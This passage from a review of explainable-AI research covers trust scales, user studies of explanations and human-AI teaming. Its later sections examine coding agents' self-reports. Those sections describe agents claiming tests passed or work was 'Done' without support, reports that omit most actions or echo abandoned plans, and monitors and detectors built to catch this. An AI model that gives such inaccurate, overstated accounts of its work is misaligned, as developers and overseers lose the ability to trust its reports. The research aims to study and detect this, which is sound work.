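*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trust and distrust can be measured on a single scale. In the study, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems. A single scale fitted their answers poorly, and separate scales fitted better. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, also objects to combining the two.

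The difference matters for a system like the ticket agent. Suppose a teacher trusts it to read websites but is wary of its assumptions, and gives all seven trust statements and all five distrust statements a 6 out of 7. Reversing the distrust scores turns each 6 into a 2, so the average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12, or about 4.3. A teacher with no opinion, who answers 4 throughout, gets almost the same score.

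Scharowski and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. For example, a teacher who distrusts the agent may still pay because the booking closes at noon. An explanation should help people trust a system as much as it deserves, which may mean trusting it less. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly during a session because it can fall quickly after an obvious mistake.

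### What ratings alone can establish

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) relied mainly on ratings. They showed 128 people charts that explain an AI's predictions, such as SHAP plots and heat maps, in seven settings that included credit risk and circuit-board inspection. Participants saw every chart once alone and once with a text explanation by an LLM, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated their understanding of the model and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5. With the text, the average rating for understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

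This is a within-subjects design, in which every participant sees both versions. Researchers can compare each person's ratings of the two versions, so it matters less that some people give higher ratings than others. But seeing one version can affect how people rate the other. The text raised reported understanding by 0.46 points among participants who first saw the charts alone, and by 0.25 points among those who first saw the text.

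A between-subjects design avoids this problem by showing each participant only one version, but it needs more people. Truss and colleagues made this kind of comparison using only the first half of each session, before anyone had switched. Understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). This comparison is less precise than the main one, so it doesn't rule out an effect on trust.

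The study therefore gives good evidence that people felt they understood more, and weaker evidence that they trusted the predictions more. Participants never had to apply what they had read or reject a bad prediction, so the study does not show that their understanding improved or that the predictions deserved more trust.

The time people spent on each page is a reason to doubt that they understood as much as they felt they did. Of the seven explanations, the one for the circuit-board heat map produced the largest gain in perceived understanding. It was about 200 words long, yet half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time they took to rate it. Few people can read 200 words that quickly, so many participants probably felt they understood more after skimming a confident text. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may create an illusion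 of understanding, and recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

### When preferences point the wrong way

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings and prediction tasks with actual decisions. Its two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who received explanations saw both kinds. The AI was wrong about six of the 24 meals.

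In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for a real decision. In the other experiment, people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and explanations.

The people who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar meals by 62% to 38%, and trusted that version more. The people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists by 63% to 37%, and trusted those more. A designer who ran only the prediction experiment would have chosen the version that the people making decisions liked less.

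But the decision-makers' preferences were also misleading, because they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, which made them worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar meals. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can ignore the explanation when making a decision. The ingredient lists took more thought to check, so people may have accepted the recommendation without checking them. The lists may also have made the AI look competent. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

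The researchers also asked 11 people to make the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as the people in the prediction experiment had. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. This is a problem for HCI research more widely, because thinking aloud is a standard technique.

### The better of the person and the AI

The decision-makers who saw explanations answered 74% of the meal questions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 46% for those with no AI. But even the group that saw explanations did no better than someone who accepted every recommendation, who would have scored 75%.

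Whether AI appears to help often depends on this choice of comparison. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). The main analysis compared them with whichever did better alone in each experiment, the person or the AI, and found that they did worse (g = −0.23).

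The negative figure does not mean that AI made people worse at their tasks, and it does not compare AI with and without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues examined explanations by comparing the results of experiments that included them with those of experiments that did not, and found no significant difference. This is fairly weak evidence that explanations don't help, because the experiments also differed in many other ways, and an average over all kinds of explanation could hide some that help and some that harm.

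Whether people or the AI were better at the task made a clearer difference. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

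The aquarium case doesn't fully fit either group, because the agent is probably better at reading ticket pages but only the teacher knows where the children live. In nearly all the experiments, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the data. It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

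This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory because other features of those experiments could be responsible. The explanations may also have merely persuaded people to accept more of the AI's answers, which raises their scores if the AI is usually right, even if they become no better at spotting its mistakes.

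### Scripted agents, small samples and simulated participants

Buçinca and colleagues scripted their AI, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues generated its output in advance, so that differences between runs would not affect the results. But a scripted agent makes mistakes only where the researcher puts them. A participant who encounters an error in every fourth answer may learn to watch for errors, unlike a teacher whose agent has been right for a month.

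Studies with agents also tend to be small, because sessions are long and participants need some expertise. *Agentic Path Maps* had 48 participants, as many as the researchers could afford. To get more data from each participant, the researchers used a mixed design. Everyone saw one display with a single analysis and another with several (three for half the participants, nine for the other half).

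Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Two of the 12 Magentic-UI participants noticed the agent's assumption about residency. If they were a random sample of users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. In a between-subjects study with 24 people in each group, if 12 people in one group and 17 in the other catch an error, the difference could easily be due to chance. The number of errors tested also matters, because a thousand people who see the same six errors provide good evidence about those six but not about other mistakes an agent might make.

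Researchers who collect many measures can also find an effect by luck. If a study has eight independent measures and explanations affect none of them, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Preregistration helps because researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so readers can see any later changes, such as the removal of outliers in *Agentic Path Maps*. It does not improve the measures themselves, and the main results of Truss and colleagues' preregistered study are still ratings.

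Researchers can get a larger sample by replacing people with LLMs. A researcher could tell a model to act as a teacher, show it the agent's trace, ask whether it would pay, and repeat this a thousand times for little money. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, this is an evaluation without people, so its results are only as reliable as the evidence that simulated answers match real ones.

Simulated teachers may be a poor match for real ones. The model receives the whole trace as input, whereas much of the difficulty for people is deciding what to read. It also has no class of children, so the researcher has to invent the facts that the agent failed to ask about. And if the simulated teacher and the ticket agent use similar models, they may make the same assumption about residency. Vaccaro and her co-authors raise a similar concern in *AutoAnalysis* about using one AI model to check another's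 work, noting that even models from different families can make similar errors. Simulated participants may be more useful for rehearsing a study, since they can help a researcher find confusing instructions or a badly planted error before recruiting teachers.

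## Explaining the system around the model

Ehsan and Riedl argue in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that an explanation can be useful without revealing anything about a model's internals. Companies keep the internals of most leading models private, and few users could understand them anyway, so the paper suggests explaining the people, data and software around the model instead.

Many answers to "why" questions lie outside the model. For example, one facial recognition system disproportionately misclassified women of colour because of who appeared in its training data.

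When they asked ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers, it made up authors and publication details. It also said the paper's framework had three dimensions instead of two, a mistake that Ehsan nearly missed despite being an author. A student using ChatGPT for homework needs to know when to distrust a summary, and a list of active neurons would not help with that.

### What a user can do with an explanation

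Ehsan and Riedl judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning what a user can do with the information in it. Someone might change their request, contest a decision, or learn when not to use the system. They argue that many explanations have failed in practice because users could have guessed the information, could not easily check it or had no use for it. "Children's tickets cost less than adults'" would fail because the teacher could have guessed it. "This total rises by $5 for each child from outside New England" would give the teacher something to correct. Ehsan and Riedl specify that the actions should be informed. This matters because the teacher could also act on a false note that tickets are cheaper on Tuesdays.

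People can misjudge whether an explanation helps them act. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared people's ratings of how actionable explanations were with their scores on tests of actionability. Explanations that used Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, raised the average rating from 3.97 to 4.46, but the test score only from 0.49 to 0.55. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would change a result, raised the test score to 1.05, and showing people how the algorithm worked raised it to 1.36.

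*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a similar problem with an agent that displayed only its numerical estimates of how good each available action was. The researchers showed these numbers in good faith, but people both with and without a background in AI trusted the numbers more than they should have. People without an AI background took their own confusion as a sign that the agent must be intelligent, while people with one expected the numbers to be useful later.

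### What colleagues did with the same advice

Social transparency shows users how other people have dealt with a system's output. Each entry records who did what, when and why (the "4W"). Colleagues supply this information, so it is available even if the model is completely closed.

In Ehsan and Riedl's example, a software seller called Aziz has to quote a price to a client. An AI tool recommends a price and lists the main factors, such as sales targets, costs and what other clients pay. Aziz bids that price, and the client finds it too high and walks out. Suppose the screen had also shown that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation, and that Jess, a director, had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Aziz could then have offered a discount or phoned Jess before bidding. The model's own explanation could not have included these facts,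 because the model did not take them into account.

*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) reports an interview study with 29 participants. Eight were sellers, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare. Each played a seller whose AI tool recommended a price of $100. They chose a price and rated their confidence out of 10, then did both again after reading a summary of colleagues' decisions and three colleagues' entries. The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Participants considered what colleagues had done and why about equally important, and more important than who had done it or when.

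The entries clearly changed people's minds, but there was no real client to accept or refuse the new prices, so nobody knows whether they were better. Everyone had read about a director selling below cost, which would make most people go lower. The prices also moved much closer together, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. Participants may have learned something useful about the situation, or they may have copied their imaginary colleagues. The researchers say they did not design the study to measure the effect of social transparency, and they call their findings formative, meaning that they help develop the idea rather than evaluate it. Ehsan and Riedl later wrote that the study had found that social transparency helped people calibrate their trust in the AI, but the study only recorded participants saying so and did not test it.

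Some participants did not want colleagues to see their past performance, and others worried about groupthink or having too many comments to read. A security analyst said you are safe if at least one other person has done something similar, because this spreads the risk. That is a good reason to want the record, but it also means the record can make a bad decision feel safe. Contributing to the record also takes time, and one participant said it was very hard to get busy cancer doctors to give feedback to a system.

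Ehsan and colleagues suggest summarising and filtering the entries, checking their quality, and marking those that predate a change to the model. One participant thought each team should decide how much to share. These measures could make a shared record more useful, but they do not help a teacher who uses the ticket agent alone. A school district could pool its teachers' notes, and a note such as "We had to pay extra for six children from New York" would be what the teacher needed. But another teacher would first have to make the mistake, realise why it happened and write it down.

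### Rationales written from the outside

Software can also explain a system from its inputs and outputs, without access to how the system made its decisions. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) did this for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The researchers asked 60 people to play and explain each move aloud, which produced over 2,000 samples. They then trained a neural network to turn the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence a player might say. For example, the network's explanation for a step forward was that the path ahead was clear and it was safe to move.

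The researchers call these sentences rationales and acknowledge that a rationale may not reveal how the agent made its decision. In a first study, 128 people rated the network's rationales above randomly chosen ones from the players, but below the best human ones.

In the second study, 65 people compared rationales from two versions of the network, one that received only the area around the frog and one that received the whole board. Of these, 48 said the whole-board rationales made them more confident in the agent, and 15 chose the other version. Participants thought the whole-board agent planned ahead and the other reacted to whatever was in front of it. Both sets of rationales described the same moves, made by human players, so the difference in confidence came entirely from the text.

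The whole-board rationales could also be less accurate. The researchers had found that an agent could learn to play Frogger well with only a limited view of the board. If such an agent came with whole-board rationales, they might mention a truck the agent had no information about, and people would still prefer them.

Ehsan and colleagues present this as a trade-off. Rationales are quick and easy to understand, but designers may need to add more technical explanations when accuracy matters. Ehsan and Riedl defend the approach by comparing it to human conversation, in which people can explain themselves usefully without knowing what their neurons are doing. This is a fair point about the level of detail a listener needs, but a weaker defence of rationales that get the reasons wrong, because someone who relies on a false reason may do the wrong thing next. LLMs can now write a rationale for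 any action without special training, but these rationales may not match the models' computation either.

### Testing the model with smaller questions

Ehsan and Riedl also suggest probing the model through its inputs and outputs. A program breaks the user's question into smaller ones that are easier to check, puts them to the model, and shows the user the answers. If the model gets a simple part wrong, the user has a reason to doubt the main answer.

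*Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) tested this on models answering questions that required combining several facts. When the smaller questions were reasonably good, they helped people predict how the model would do on a particular question, but the programs that wrote them still had considerable room for improvement. This is better evidence than the Frogger ratings because people had to use what they had learned, although predicting a model is still a simplified task.

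Probing can also mislead. A program checking the aquarium total might ask the model for the cost of 50 tickets at $25.95 and of 6 tickets at $39.95. The model would answer $1,297.50 and $239.70. Both answers are correct and add up to the wrong total of $1,537.20, so the teacher would probably trust that total more. Asking "Where do the children live?" would expose the problem, but the program would need a way to identify residency as relevant. The answers also come from new runs of the model, so they show what it tends to do, not what happened in the run that produced the total.

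### Showing where the design does not fit

Seamful design is named in contrast to "seamless" design, the usual ideal, in which software hides its complications. A seam is a mismatch between what designers assumed and how people use the system. The standard example of seamful design is a map of a building's Wi-Fi coverage, which helps people choose where to sit even though it doesn't fix the weak spots.

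*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to AI with a story about a loan officer, Nadia. Her software rejects Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers, and nothing in its list of reasons looks wrong. But the developers last updated the software when applicants could have only three active loans. The rules now allow five, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew about the mismatch, she could ask for a manual review.

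To find seams, a team first lists what could go wrong, such as users relying too heavily on the AI. It then asks what its own members might do to cause each failure, at any stage from collecting the data to updating the finished system. The team writes down each seam as the difference between what it expected and what could really happen. Finally, it chooses to show the seams that would help users act on a recommendation, contest it, or adapt it to their own purposes.

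For the ticket agent, the expectation might be that a request includes everything that affects the price, but teachers leave out where the children live. The display could then read, "This agent does not ask where visitors live, so it may apply the wrong discount."

The researchers tried the process with 43 people, including designers, data scientists and five loan officers. Only one already knew about seamful design, but all of them identified at least one seam in the loan scenario. They produced 85 seams and chose to show 47. They also applied the idea to their own fields. One participant recalled an airline pricing system built on data from before the pandemic, and thought that travel agents who knew this would neither have trusted it blindly nor rejected it completely.

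This is reasonable evidence that people can learn the process in about an hour. It doesn't show that participants found the most important seams, or that loan officers make better decisions when they see the seams. Participants also wanted to know how much each seam mattered, since one that affects 35% of decisions deserves more attention than one that affects 10%. Some expected conflicts inside companies, because a product team may not want to publicize a weakness that an ethics team wants to show.

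A team can only reveal mismatches it has thought of. Ehsan and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend repeating the process after release, for example every three months. They also argue that even a partial list is useful because it gives users somewhere to start looking. That is probably true for the teacher, who could check the discount in a minute once they knew it might be wrong.

### What caused this particular answer

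None of these methods shows what caused a particular output. The reader of the loan story learns that Ahmed's four loans triggered the rejection, but a real loan officer would know only that the software used an old limit and that Ahmed was over it. The software might have rejected him for another reason as well. Similarly, the teacher would learn from the note about discounts that the agent could have used the resident price, but not whether it did or why.

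Ehsan and Riedl reply that people can often act without knowing the cause, and that even if researchers looked inside the model, it is unclear what users could do with the findings. This argument works well for Nadia, who needs only a good reason to request a review, but it is less convincing for an engineer who has to stop the agent from assuming that customers are residents. The engineer could add a question about residency without knowing the cause, but would not know whether the same fault might produce other assumptions.

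In the 2021 comparison of explanations, people scored highest on the tests of actionability when they saw how the algorithm worked. This also complicates Ehsan and Riedl's argument, because it shows that knowing the mechanism can be very useful when it is simple enough to understand. The case for explaining the system around an LLM therefore depends mainly on how hard the model is to explain. Ehsan and Riedl do not claim to have a complete solution, but say that a human-centred approach will at least help researchers ask the right questions.

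### Proposals for agents

Agents have more parts outside the model that designers can explain than simple chatbots do. Ehsan and Riedl note that when a system links several components, such as a web search that supplies text to an LLM, people can inspect what goes into and comes out of each one. Several papers from the CHI 2026 workshop suggest which parts of these longer processes to show users, but they have not yet established that their designs help.

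*Less Interaction But More Explanation* recommends action-process and coordination explanations as well as the uncertainty warning the teacher needed. Suppose one agent finds the aquarium price and another pays. An action-process explanation could list the pages the first agent opened and the price it selected. A coordination explanation could show that the first agent passed on only the total, so the second could not notice the assumption.

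The paper also considers whether people see an AI system as the source of an action or merely as a channel, and how this affects their trust. The distinction fits the teacher's mistake, because someone who thinks the agent is just passing on the aquarium's price has no reason to look for a choice the agent made.

*From Black-Box Filters to Agentic Pipelines* (2026) is about systems that moderate videos and comments for online publishers by making a series of decisions, and that may publish material automatically. The paper argues that moderators need explanations to oversee these systems, while the audience needs to know where content came from. It recommends that moderators be able to trace decisions, adjust the system's sensitivity, and hand over responsibility gradually. A publisher might first let the system suggest decisions, and later let it approve routine comments by itself.

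The proposal draws on a feasibility study of a moderation system, eight interviews with publishing experts and an experiment with 499 people. The experiment was about psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. It may help explain how people relate to such a system, but it did not test whether tracing or gradual delegation improves moderation. A test of delegation would need to compare moderators who adopt the system gradually with moderators who use full automation from the start, and count the bad decisions each group misses.

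Coding agents raise a similar problem over longer periods. Developers usually review a diff, a list of the changed lines. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that each change can look fine while the program as a whole drifts from its intended structure. It proposes a display, which it calls a causal graph, that connects the agent's decisions across time, tool calls and parts of the program. But a record that one action followed another, or used its result, would not show why the model chose either action.

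### Explanation as dialogue

A user could also ask the agent for an explanation. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) argues that researchers too often study explanations as fixed text, when people increasingly get them through conversation. Timing, tone and the chance to ask again can affect whether an explanation is useful.

They illustrate this with Margaret, a 72-year-old whose health app advises her to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks why, the app lists her fatigue reports, blood pressure readings and a medication score of 61%. The answer is accurate but confuses her, and she says nothing at her next appointment. The app could have given her one point at a time and asked whether she wanted to know more. By Ehsan and Riedl's standard, the original answer failed because it did not lead her to talk to her doctor.

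Mathur and Desai call their paper a provocation, and its three scenarios are adapted from earlier research rather than drawn from a new experiment. The older adults who saw the Rosey storyboards wanted to ask follow-up questions, which supports the general idea but doesn't show that conversations help people catch mistakes.

Another scenario shows how they could make things worse. David tells a travel assistant that he has a child and likes the outdoors. It recommends a destination, and when he asks why, it reminds him of what he said. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether his preferences influenced the recommendation or the assistant used them afterwards to make it sound reasonable. Mathur and Desai warn that such a fluent, personal answer may encourage too much trust.

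If the teacher asked about the price of a child's ticket, it would be safer for the software to quote the relevant lines of the ticket page than for the model to write an explanation.

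## What the agent's records contain and what its own report leaves out

Software can quote the ticket page because the action log contains the page's text. A run usually leaves this log, a stated plan and a self-report. The model writes the plan and the self-report but not the log, so researchers can check both against the log.

The log is limited too, because it contains only what each tool returned, and the agent chooses the commands. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that ran a program to check code for errors but kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

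### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these records across 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between coding agents and developers working on their own projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 83% of the sessions.

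A sentence such as "I'll run the tests" can't be compared directly with a command. The researchers therefore sorted planned steps, tool calls and claims into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, fetching material from a network, managing task lists or other agents, and everything else. Each record then became a sequence of these types.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the resident discount in a program that prices aquarium trips. The three records might look like this:

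| Record | Content | Types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Read the pricing code, correct it, run the tests | read, write, execute |
| Log | Open the code, open the tests, run the tests, open the price list, edit the code, reopen it, edit it again, reopen it | read, read, execute, read, write, read, write, read |
| Self-report | "I corrected the pricing code and ran the tests." | write, execute |

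The agent ran the tests before it changed the code and never ran them again. Its report is literally true, but most developers reading it would think the corrected code had passed.

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the plan, L is the log and |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of types that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series is "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

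Omission is the share of the log that the report leaves out:

Om(L, R) = 1 − m / |L|

R is the report and m is the number of log entries that its claims refer to. Each claim counts for at most one entry. The two claims here cover two of the eight entries, so omission is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

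The report's "write, execute" appears in that order in the plan, which gives 2/2. In the log, the only "execute" comes before both edits, so the longest match is one step, which gives 1/2. Repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to what the agent planned than to what it did.

If the agent had run the tests again at the end, divergence and repair would both be zero. Omission would rise slightly, to 0.78, because the log would have one more entry. Divergence and repair depend only on the types of action, not on which files the agent read or edited. An agent that planned to edit the pricing code but edited the opening hours instead could still have a divergence of zero.

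### How much of the work the report mentions

Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report without the log and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, leaving out any that merely seemed likely. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that match the log with the share of the log that the list covers. The average F1 was 0.202 out of 1, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

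Much of this follows from the lengths of the sessions and reports. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim is matched to only one log entry, so a report that makes four claims about 59 actions can't have an omission score below 0.93. "I updated the price on all twelve ticket pages" would count as a single edit. A list of four actions would have an F1 of only 0.13 even if all four were correct. A developer would also guess that the agent had opened a file before editing it, but the model was told not to make such guesses. The two averages therefore show that reports are very short compared with the work, but not that they leave out the wrong things.

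More worryingly, a report that leaves out a lot is hardly a warning sign. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. The model's ability to reconstruct the log did not depend on how closely the agent had followed its plan.

### Reports that drift back towards the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions from which the researchers could extract a plan, average divergence was 0.36, and agents dropped 28% of the steps they had announced. An agent that finds the fault in an unexpected file should change its plan, so divergence isn't necessarily bad. It did not predict whether the developer later corrected the code (odds ratio 1.00).

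The median repair score was zero, and 39% of sessions had a positive score, meaning that the report resembled the plan more than the log. But repair scores rose as agents diverged further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to match the log when agents kept to their plans, and to match the original plan when agents abandoned it.

The researchers connect this with Lucy Suchman's 1987 argument that people use plans as loose guides and afterwards often make their actions look planned. They do not claim that agents mean to mislead anyone. A model might base its summary on the plan, or its training might favour coherent stories.

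Part of the pattern also follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. Any sequence that the report shares with the plan must then also appear in the log, so repair can't be positive. The more planned steps the agent drops, the higher repair can go. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but this doesn't remove this link between divergence and repair. Comparing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much of the drift comes from the way agents write.

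### False claims and a check that failed

A report can leave out most of a run and still be true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false. They used simple rules to match claims to log entries, such as looking for a file name, and a language model judged the claims the rules couldn't place. By this method, 35.3% of claims had no support in the log.

They then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand, without seeing its verdicts. Their verdicts matched the model's on 56% of claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement and the measure corrects for agreement by chance. The model had accepted 67% of the claims, but they accepted only 36%. One claim they rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had only searched the test files.

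The researchers therefore published the 35.3% figure but concluded only that the real rate is probably higher. The omission result is safer because a lenient model can only make reports seem to mention more of the log than they do, so correcting its mistakes would reveal more omissions.

Yang and colleagues instead had one researcher compare 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records behind them and another check the results. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. The sample came from developers who had chosen to publish their sessions, so the rate may be different in private company projects.

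They also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what it achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done." Another announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered an older version. A developer who looked for passing tests in the first case or a healthy service in the second would have found them. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent activity.

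Agents' reports of failure seem to be more reliable than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, nine reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the records, but with so few reports, the true rate of conflict among them could plausibly be as high as 16%.

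### When leaving something out is a fault

A summary has to omit most of what happened, which helps the reader when the omitted steps aren't needed to check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 1,177 steps from web agents' runs and judged that only a quarter were needed to check the final answers.

The omission score gives a failed page load the same weight as the step that sets the price. It also doesn't capture the teacher's problem, because the agent's assumption about residency was not a tool call. A report that listed every tool call would have an omission score of zero even if it left out that assumption.

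*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a better test by checking whether a reader can answer questions about the run. For 37 software-repair tasks, a language model used the full record to write questions on topics such as failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks. The model then answered 4,799 of these questions using different parts of the record. It scored 52% with the agents' reports, 74% with everything shown on the screen, and 93% with the full record. The agents scored 94% when asked directly, so they could have supplied most of the missing information.

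Some of that information was important. In one task, the agent found that on certain websites, a user who changed their password could get a server error on their other devices. Its progress reports did not make this clear, so a developer relying on them might not know to ask about it. On the questions that two models picked out as important for supervision, reports still did about 36 points worse than the full record.

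Length explains only part of the gap. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, scores rose by about eight points. Two people examined a sample of the missing facts and judged that the reports had mentioned more than half of them, but without enough detail to answer the question. In the pricing example, "ran the tests" mentions the test run but leaves out when it happened.

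This is good evidence that agents could write more informative reports without making them longer. It is weaker evidence about how often people are misled, because language models wrote the questions, answered them and did most of the grading, and no developers used the reports to make decisions. The questions may also favour details that a supervisor doesn't need, such as exact file names.

Trying to eliminate false claims could also make omission worse. Yang and colleagues point out that if developers penalise only false statements, an agent can improve its score by saying less. For example, "I looked into the tickets" is hard to fault, but the teacher learns nothing from it. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing an accurate report with both an overstated one and an overcautious one, and scoring the report separately from the work it describes.

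### Linking claims to evidence

Several tools are designed to make reports easier to check by connecting them to the log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes one that runs alongside Codex and copies its messages, tool calls and outputs. Ordinary software organises these records by fixed rules. A language model then groups them into steps and phases and adds labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the report and follow the links back to a file or test result. For the pricing program, the reviewer could see that no test followed the last edit.

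The accuracy of the links depends on the model that draws them, and a wrong link could make an unsupported claim look well founded. Kim and colleagues say that the structure above the copied records is an interpretation, while the records themselves do not depend on it. They demonstrate the tool on an analysis of air-quality data and a coding task. These examples show how a review could work, but not whether reviewers catch more errors.

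*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) starts from the task's requirements instead of the agent's claims. It counts a requirement as satisfied only if something in the trace supports it, and it separates support in the agent's own text from support in a tool's output. It also identifies points where the agent acts as if it has met a requirement but the trace contains no evidence that it has. A second step turns the results into a written explanation. The teacher's wrong total would pass this check, because the ticket page and the calculation support every requirement in the request.

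Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check claims automatically. It gives a language model the report, the earlier records and guidance based on the errors the researchers had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. When they asked the same model to look for such claims without the guidance, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were false or unsupported. FaithDetector did much better than the model that failed the hand check in the earlier study, but the two studies used different models and instructions, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. The researchers also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They recommend it as an aid to reviewers but have not yet tested whether it improves reviewers' decisions.

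A tool can also look for decisions that the report never mentions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, organise the records of a run by fixed rules and give them to a monitoring model, which picks out choices that the user should check. One test used real coding sessions that stopped just before the developer gave feedback. Organising the records improved seven of eight models' scores for identifying the decision, but the best score was only 0.52 out of 1.

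### XAgen

Developers of multi-agent systems need to know which agent caused a problem. For *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at one company, ten in technical jobs and two specialists in other fields with little AI expertise. Interviewees found existing logs hard to learn, and some had to add their own code to see what was happening. One complained of waiting ten minutes for a whole run to finish just to check a fix. Another said agents carry on even when an earlier result is clearly wrong.

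XAgen turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools that lights up as the run proceeds. Selecting a box shows its instructions, tool calls and output, and the user can add comments or edit the instructions and run the system again. A language model also scores each task's output against the task's goal and any user comments. A ring around the box shows the average score over past runs.

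Eight employees tried to improve two systems that the researchers had deliberately set up badly, one for designing a webpage and one for writing a literature review. They used XAgen on one system and raw logs with AgentOps, a commercial dashboard for developers, on the other. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best and the comment boxes least, possibly because each session lasted only 20 minutes.

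Wang and colleagues conclude from what participants said that XAgen helped people find failures. They did not measure how many faults participants found or how long they took, but plan to do so next. They also haven't tested the accuracy of the scoring model, even though some participants copied its comments straight into the agents' instructions. If the scoring model is as lenient as the model that judged claims in the SWE-chat study, the flowchart will make failing agents look successful.

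### Explanation packets

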